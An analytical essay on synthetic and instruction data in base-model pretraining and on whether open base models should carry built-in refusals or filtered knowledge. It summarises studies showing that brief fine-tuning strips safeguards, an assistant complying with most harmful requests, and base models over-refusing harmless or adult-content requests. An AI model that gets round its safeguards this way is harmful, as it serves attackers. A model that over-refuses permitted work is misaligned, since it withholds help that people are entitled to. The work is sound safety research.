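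DeepSeek-V3-Base, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on other models' answers by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained it only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, even in the cooldown. But some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly.

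One way to keep AI-generated text out of pretraining data is to use old text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that its web data from before 2023 contains little AI-generated text, and that the share will probably grow in newer crawls. It leaves open whether this will harm models. A model trained only on old text knows nothing recent. A developer can instead try to detect and remove AI-written pages, as Microsoft AI did, but no filter will catch all of them.

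As AI-written pages accumulate, modeling the web becomes a different goal from modeling human writers. A model that perfectly predicted a crawl from 2026 would sometimes produce chatbot answers, because the crawl contains them. By the strict definition, that model would not be a base model, even though its developer added nothing to the crawl.

Rephrased web pages make the boundary harder to draw. *Trinity Large*, from the American company Arcee AI, describes three released versions of a model with 400 billion parameters. One of them, TrueBase, is a checkpoint from after 10 trillion tokens, before Arcee AI added any instruction data or lowered the learning rate. The company presents it as a rare chance to study what a model learns "from the data alone".

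Some of that data was synthetic. The full run used 17 trillion tokens, and its designers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, largely by rephrasing. Only 7 trillion tokens came after the TrueBase checkpoint, so if the run used all of the synthetic text, TrueBase trained on at least 1 trillion tokens of it. If the synthetic text was also spread evenly through the run, TrueBase trained on nearly 5 trillion. TrueBase is therefore a good model for studying the effects of leaving out instruction data, but not for studying what a network learns from human-written text alone.

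### Quizzes, unprompted answers and style

When annealing *Hunyuan-TurboS*, Tencent masked the loss on some tokens and kept a moderate share of crawled web text in the mixture. Both were precautions against drift, in which a base model starts writing test questions when it should be continuing open-ended text. Tencent doesn't specify which tokens it masked, but they were probably the questions. It also doesn't report how often drift occurred with and without these precautions.

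Anyone can check an open model for the same drift by giving it no prompt. A blog post, *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024), did this with the base version of Llama 3 8B, which produced a small algebra exercise with three options and the letter of the correct one. Microsoft's Phi-3 began what looked like a programming question followed by an assistant's response.

Such a sample shows that a corpus probably contains quizzes, but not how many. Always picking the most probable token favours text that recurs in nearly the same form, so the output can resemble ten thousand exercises made from one template rather than a million unique web pages. Researchers can estimate the proportion of quizzes by drawing many random samples and classifying them.

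Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether base models try to answer a question or merely continue the text. They gave several models 500 competition-style mathematics problems with no instruction or template, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify the responses. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. Llama and DeepSeek models did so more often when the prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often without a template, and the researchers call it a "nearly pure base model".

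The two Qwen2.5-Math models also solved more problems without a template. The table shows their average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Description of a user and an assistant | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

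Solved examples usually help a base model by showing it what to do. Here they lowered the scores by more than a third compared with the question alone. Alibaba had included question-answer pairs from a chat model in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data, and Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that it trained on each question and answer as one text. If so, the question alone would be the most familiar of the four prompts. They did not have access to the training data, so this is still a hypothesis.

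DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen2.5 were probably both trained on some text by other language models, but only Qwen2.5 treats every question as a request. Perhaps transcripts scattered through a web crawl influence a model less than question-answer pairs in a uniform format. The models also differ in size, the amount of mathematics in their data, and much else, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Some recent base models still continue a prompt instead of answering it. For the teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026), University of New Mexico staff ran four prompts through the base version of Ministral-3-8B, which Mistral AI released in December 2025. When asked to list three causes of the First World War, the model produced part of a homework-help page, with user names and timestamps from 2013, but never listed the causes. Four prompts are enough to show that this behaviour exists,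 but too few to show how common it is.

The best evidence on longer texts comes from Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave models the first 500 words of human texts in many genres, from memoirs to press reports, and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. They combined 67 grammatical and lexical features into six dimensions, such as how narrative or persuasive a text is. For each dimension, they divided the average difference between human and model by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The overall score is the length of the vector of these six values, so a lower score means a closer match.

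Milička and colleagues treat OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively "clean" because it had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning and they believe it was OpenAI's last model without synthetic training data. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests. Davinci-002 did well, particularly on a dimension where most other models failed. But the best match in English came from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and they couldn't rule out that it had been trained on other models' text.

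A possibly contaminated model can therefore imitate human style better than a clean one. Llama 3.1 is newer and probably much larger, which may outweigh any harm from its data. The result also fits the formula for mixtures, since a small Llama 3 model wrote a quiz when it had no prompt, but 500 words of a memoir strongly indicate what kind of text should follow.

The benchmark averages the differences before measuring their size, so a model that made half of its stories too dry and the other half too dramatic could get a nearly perfect score. The researchers' plots of individual texts are more informative, and show that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 gave some very different texts almost the same style.

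Their results for Czech were much worse. Neither davinci-002 nor Llama 3.1 produced usable text, and the researchers conclude that no functional base model exists for the language. So a model that predicts human writing well in English can still be useless at predicting it in Czech, regardless of what its developer added to the corpus.

### Six tests of generality

No single test covers everything that people expect of a base model. A researcher could combine these:

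| Test | Procedure | Possible sign of instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended continuation | Give the model openings from novels, letters, minutes and forum threads, and sometimes nothing | The text turns into a quiz or a tidy summary |
| Held-out loss by genre | Measure how well the model predicts new human texts of each kind | Loss rises in some genres but not in others |
| Output diversity | Sample hundreds of continuations of one opening | The continuations resemble one another more than people's do |
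| Calibration | Group predictions by probability and check how often they come true in human text | The model expects answers more often than people give them |
| Few-shot learning | Show examples of an invented task without explaining it | The model ignores the pattern, or does better without examples |
| Reaction to a template | Ask the same questions bare, with a described conversation, and with the developer's chat template | Bare questions get answers, or special tokens work immediately |

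The template test has given the clearest results so far. Besides Qwen2.5's behaviour, Kissane and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen 1.5 handled its chat model's template easily, while Gemma 2 mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until they changed the wording. A template's special tokens don't occur in ordinary web text. If a base model responds to them fluently, its developer probably trained it on conversations in that format, though the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" may also have helped it respond.

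The Qwen2.5-Math scores raise a concern about few-shot learning, but they come from mathematics problems that the models could already solve. A better test would be an invented task, such as one where the prompt labels cheerful reviews "blue" and angry ones "green", or swaps the usual labels. A general predictor should follow the pattern in the examples, but a model that has read millions of ordinary sentiment questions might give the usual answer instead.

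None of the studies of base models described here reports held-out loss by genre or calibration on open-ended text. The style benchmark partly covers diversity, but it has only one continuation per text in each setting, so it can't show how much a model's continuations of the same opening vary. Loss by genre, calibration and diversity are the most important measurements for judging whether a model is a base model in the strict sense, because they compare the model's probabilities with what people write.

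To measure the effects of instruction data fairly, researchers need two models that differ only in that data. Bilibili's Index-1.9B and Index-1.9B-Pure are such a pair, or nearly are. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) offers two versions of a 36-billion-parameter base model, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. The version with instruction data scores higher on most benchmarks.

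Even in a good pair, instruction data that makes up 7% of a mixture replaces other text, so the loss on novels may rise only because the model trained on fewer novels. To check this, one could train a third model with the same 7% given to text unrelated to novels or instructions, such as computer code. If its loss on novels rises equally, the cause is the missing text and not the instructions. Answer order can also distort calibration tests. Minder and colleagues' models chose whichever answer letter came first about 95% of the time, so a preference for "A" on a multiple-choice test could be mistaken for misplaced confidence.

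Models trained only on question-answer pairs would probably fail several of these tests, since their training data contains hardly any other kind of document. A model trained with a few percent of instruction data could easily have mixed results, with normal loss on novels and meeting minutes but a strong tendency to respond like an assistant after a question.

### A misleading "before" model

*DeepSeek-R1* made the question urgent by showing that reinforcement learning could turn a base model into a reasoning model without SFT. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote longer solutions and began to check its own work, which researchers called the "aha moment". Many groups tried to reproduce this with the smaller Qwen2.5 models.

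*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that Qwen2.5 may not be representative, because it already follows instructions and reflects on its answers. The researchers ran the same kind of training on ten base models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems for each, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for five of the models and describes how often these models did things such as checking an answer.

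| Base model | Before | After | Checking and similar habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | Rose three- or fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | Rose three- or fourfold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | Rose from almost none to about half of responses |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | Common from the start, little change |

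Experiments on Qwen2.5 alone would suggest that reinforcement learning improves answers without teaching a model to check them, but the Mistral results suggest that it does teach checking. Zeng and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's early habits to the large amount of synthetic data in its pretraining. They didn't train a version without that data, and Mistral's and Llama's corpora are not public, so the table compares model families rather than models known to have been trained with and without such data.

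Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base also wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore did not produce all of this habit, even in the model that made it famous. Some of it could come from people working through problems on forums, and some from the chatbot answers that DeepSeek found in its crawl.

The choice of prompt can also distort the starting score. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning until it solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME problems. Before this training, it had solved 16.7% with Qwen's own template and none with the description of a user and an assistant, so the apparent gain is either 27 or 43 percentage points. Their experiments also show that a badly matched template can destroy a model's reasoning, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds. A study that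 starts from such a template would count the rebuilt reasoning as new ability.

Studies of safety face the same problem. A team that finds SFT raises refusals of harmful requests from 48% to 90% might conclude that a little SFT is enough to make a model refuse. But if the base model refused 48% of the time because it had learned from chat data, the same SFT could leave a model that hadn't seen such data well below 90%. Comparisons of internal mechanisms before and after fine-tuning have this problem too, because fine-tuning will look like a small adjustment whenever the base model has already seen similar conversations.

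The available results suggest that early instruction data does not limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. Qwen2.5 reached the highest scores in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, and Akter and colleagues' model with reasoning data in pretraining was still far ahead after reinforcement learning. However, instruction data in pretraining resembles SFT, and Zeng and colleagues found that conventional SFT before reinforcement learning made models explore less and finish with lower scores. Perhaps the variety of the instruction data and the ordinary text around it prevent the same effect in pretraining, but neither study tested that.

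ByteDance released the Seed-OSS base model in versions with and without synthetic instruction data because such data "may affect the post-training research". The pair would allow a direct test of that effect. A team could run identical reinforcement learning on both versions, using several prompts to measure each starting score, and compare the gains and the change in self-checking. A large difference would mean that many conclusions drawn from Qwen2.5 need to be rechecked. Similar results would be harder to interpret, because ByteDance's announcement doesn't rule out crawled chatbot transcripts in either version.

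## Should open base models refuse?

Refusal built into an open base model does more to protect people who might weaken it by accident than to stop people who remove it on purpose. It can also hinder legitimate work. The best compromise is probably to release two versions, one with refusal data and one without. Dangerous knowledge needs different treatment, because removing it from only one version achieves little.

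### The case for refusal

A company that hosts a model can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the risks of open models as a shared interest of all countries, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. It calls for models that resist harmful fine-tuning. Developers tend to leave the responsibility with users. Li and colleagues, for example, accept no liability for misuse of the Index models.

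Maini et al. and Sam et al. want refusals in the pretraining corpus because further fine-tuning easily erodes refusals learned later. Maini et al. compare a model to an onion, in which post-training can peel away risks near the surface but not those absorbed early in pretraining. The argument isn't specific to open models, but it matters more for them because anyone can fine-tune their weights.

Many people who fine-tune base models have no safety data. For example, someone making a mathematics tutor may train the model only on solved problems. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, refusal dialogues helped in this situation, but only partly.

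People may use a base model without fine-tuning it, in which case any safety training must come from the developer. Arcee AI warns in its model card for the 26-billion-parameter *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* that the model is unsuitable for chatting or general use without further fine-tuning. But a warning only helps if people follow it. Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained base model continued fewer harmful texts than their standard one.

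### How easily people can remove or restore it

The case for built-in refusal is weakest when the goal is to prevent deliberate misuse. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections for open models. Their attacks on models with 6.9 billion parameters took 17 hours on two H200 GPUs for about 10,000 steps. At that speed, 500 steps would take less than an hour.

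Most of the safeguards in those earlier tests came from post-training, so refusals from pretraining might last longer, but the little evidence available isn't encouraging. SafeLM lost most of its refusals when Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful examples. They designed their own method, safety reflections, for closed models, which attackers can run and fine-tune only through the company's interfaces. With open weights, attackers also control the training data, the chat template and the decoding method.

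Restoring or protecting refusal also takes little data, as An and colleagues showed with 100 added refusals and Minder and colleagues showed with 3,000 safety examples.

A developer could therefore publish a small safety dataset alongside an unmodified base model and recommend including it in any fine-tuning. This would protect users who follow the recommendation, perhaps better than refusal dialogues in pretraining would. But built-in refusal also gives some protection to users who ignore the recommendation. How much this matters depends on how many users ignore it and how often their models receive harmful requests.

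### The case against refusal

Some legitimate work requires text that a model trained to refuse might not write. A moderation team may need invented abusive messages to train a filter, and a security team may send fake phishing emails to test a company's staff. A poison centre has to know which drugs are dangerous together. A novelist may want convincing dialogue for a swindler.

The evidence that built-in refusal would obstruct this work is mostly indirect. SafeLM refused some harmless requests, perhaps because of its fine-tuning, but neither Maini and colleagues nor Li, Tang and colleagues measured how useful it is to moderators or security staff.

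Safety data could even help with moderation. Li, Tang and colleagues found that models pretrained with safety reflections were better at classifying text as safe or unsafe than models that had only post-training alignment. But a moderation team may also need a model to write abuse, which is a different task from recognising it.

Another objection is that companies want to set their own policies. VentureBeat makes this argument for TrueBase, a checkpoint that Arcee AI trained without instruction data, and recommends it to regulated industries as a starting point for audits and custom alignment. Policies differ widely among finished assistants. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official assistant from Mistral AI, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark.

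A company that dislikes a base model's refusals can often remove them by fine-tuning, as Minder and colleagues did with about half of SafeLM's refusals of harmless requests. This costs little extra if the company was going to fine-tune a small model anyway. Fine-tuning a model as large as TrueBase is harder. Arcee AI warns in the model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, that it requires substantial computing power and expertise.

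If built-in refusal is hard for a criminal to remove, it is also hard for a hospital, because both can use the same training methods on the same weights. Its supporters therefore can't promise that it will both resist tampering and be easy to adapt. At present it seems fairly easy to change, which weakens both the case for it as a defence against criminals and the complaint that it imposes a policy on companies.

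The complaint is stronger when people don't know about the policy. RefuseWeb teaches models to decline requests for sexual or adult content as well as for malware and fraud. Hardly anyone would object to a model that refuses to help with fraud, but a publisher of romance novels might well object to one that refuses to write a love scene. A base model can pass such refusals on to every assistant built from it. The developers of those assistants may blame their own fine-tuning data, especially if nobody has told them that the pretraining data contained refusals.

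A model trained without refusals still isn't neutral, because it learns the norms that are common on the web. Developers also influence which norms it learns when they choose which pages to keep. O'Brien and colleagues note that filters can carry cultural biases and that whether a text is harmful depends on its context.

The most specific objection comes from researchers. If a base model contains undisclosed refusals, studies of post-training may credit it with behaviour that was already there. Arcee AI argues in its TrueBase announcement that most "base" releases contain some instruction data and that researchers need "a real baseline". Kim and Kim ran their main experiments on base models because companies don't disclose the alignment data behind their official assistants, but this doesn't fully solve the problem if the base models also contain undisclosed refusals.

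### Withholding behaviour or knowledge

Refusal affects how a model responds to a harmful request. A model that declines to explain how to modify a virus may still have learned the answer, and an attacker only needs to get the model to reveal it. Filtering limits what the model knows, so if the relevant papers were never in the corpus, the attacker has to supply the knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering out text about biology that is harmless in itself but related to bioweapons. They first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The strict version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version removed the same pretraining documents but sent the flagged annealing documents to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. The classifier used less than 1%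 of the computation needed to train the model.

They then asked multiple-choice questions about the filtered subjects, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the one with the milder filter scored 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU, the general exam, they scored 45.7% and 44.7%.

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of those subjects, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

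O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much this resistance helps, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Good data may be harder to get, since creating the data sets and tests they used cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. They point out that a person who can find the text could also read it without the model's help.

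Legitimate users can lose more from filtering than from refusal. A hospital could fine-tune away an unwanted refusal with a modest number of examples, but restoring missing knowledge would take much more text. In Li, Tang and colleagues' artificial world of drugs, broad filtering made models worse at answering safe questions. O'Brien and colleagues found no such loss with their narrower filter, but their separate test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap with the material they wanted to remove. We can therefore learn little from their results about what a virologist would lose.

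Many harms require no specialised knowledge that developers could remove. For example, writing an email that demands a false parcel fee takes only ordinary writing skill, which no developer would want to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

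They tested this idea on two assistants from Maini and colleagues' study, one of which was pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. That assistant was only slightly more resistant than the other to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Both models had only 1.7 billion parameters, but the results fit the suggested division, which is to use filtering for specialised dangerous knowledge and refusal training for harms such as fraud that require little such knowledge.

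The same distinction affects what a developer can safely release. A version trained without refusal data gives an attacker little that brief fine-tuning wouldn't, but an unfiltered version contains the knowledge that the developer removed from the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues did release their unfiltered model, and argued that their models are less capable than existing open ones, but the developer of a leading model couldn't make that argument.

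### What developers can release

Developers have several ways to give users a choice, or at least to tell them what is in the corpus.

| Option | Who has used it | Extra cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paired models, with and without the data | Li and colleagues; ByteDance Seed | At least one more decay phase |
| Checkpoint from before annealing | Arcee AI; Li and colleagues | Little beyond storage |
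| Published mixture | Ettinger and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues | No extra training, but possible legal and commercial problems |
| Data safety report card | Maini and colleagues | Scoring a sample and counting phrases |

Paired models allow the fairest comparison. Li and colleagues released a pair so that readers could judge how much instruction data raises benchmark scores. Training on 2.8 trillion tokens took them about 28 days on 128 Huawei processors. If the two models share everything up to the 400-billion-token decay phase, the second, Index-1.9B-Pure, took only about four more days. But its corpus was filtered, so it may have needed another full run.

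For a larger model, even repeating the final phases is expensive. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 B300 processors. Repeating the last 7 trillion tokens to make a second version would have taken about two weeks at the average speed. Arcee avoided that expense by saving a checkpoint at 10 trillion tokens, and the saving matters to a company that spent $20 million on its family of four models.

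Users of the early checkpoint get a weaker model. The table compares it with the finished base model, using scores from Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* and the model card for TrueBase. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems.

| Benchmark | TrueBase, 10 trillion tokens | Trinity-Large-Base, 17 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| MMLU | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6% | 66.0% |
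| MATH-500 | 48.2% | 65.2% |

TrueBase also handles inputs of only 8,192 tokens, compared with 512,000 for the finished model. Arcee AI recommends TrueBase for studying raw pretraining and the finished base model for fine-tuning. A company that starts from TrueBase so it can set its own refusal policy therefore gives up a good deal of ability.

Comparing the two checkpoints can't isolate the effect of instruction data, because they also differ in training length, learning rate and the rest of the mixture. It is also unclear whether the finished base model was trained on any instruction data. Arcee AI's announcement distinguishes TrueBase by its lack of instruction data, but the model card for the finished base model also lists "Instruction data: None".

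A published data mixture can settle such questions. For example, O'Brien and colleagues report that 8.43 billion tokens of their annealing data, about 17%, come from Flan. Anyone can search the published data for refusals. The European Union's disclosure form is less useful here because it omits mixture shares.

A developer that can't publish its data could instead publish a data safety report card summarizing it. Maini and colleagues propose one for every new pretraining data set and produced one for their own. One chart in it shows how a sample of pages is distributed across their harm scale from 0 to 5, and the other shows how often phrases linked to 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. They counted these phrases with Infini-gram, a tool for searching very large corpora.

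A report card like this would help a developer compare two web corpora, but it wouldn't show whether a base model is likely to refuse. Phrase counts can't distinguish instructions for fraud from a dialogue in which a speaker declines to give them, because both may contain the same words. The harm scores also include the classifiers' false positives.

Developers could make the model card more useful by adding the number of refusal dialogues, their subjects, the model that wrote them and the training phase in which they were used. Before paying to fine-tune a base model, a romance publisher could then see that it has learned to decline adult content.

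None of the paired releases varies refusals alone. Bilibili and ByteDance varied instruction data as a whole, so their pairs can't show how much refusals hinder a novelist or a security team. A developer could produce a suitable pair fairly cheaply by adding refusal dialogues only during annealing and running that phase twice, once with them and once with harmless dialogues instead. Users could then choose between the two versions, and researchers could measure the difference.
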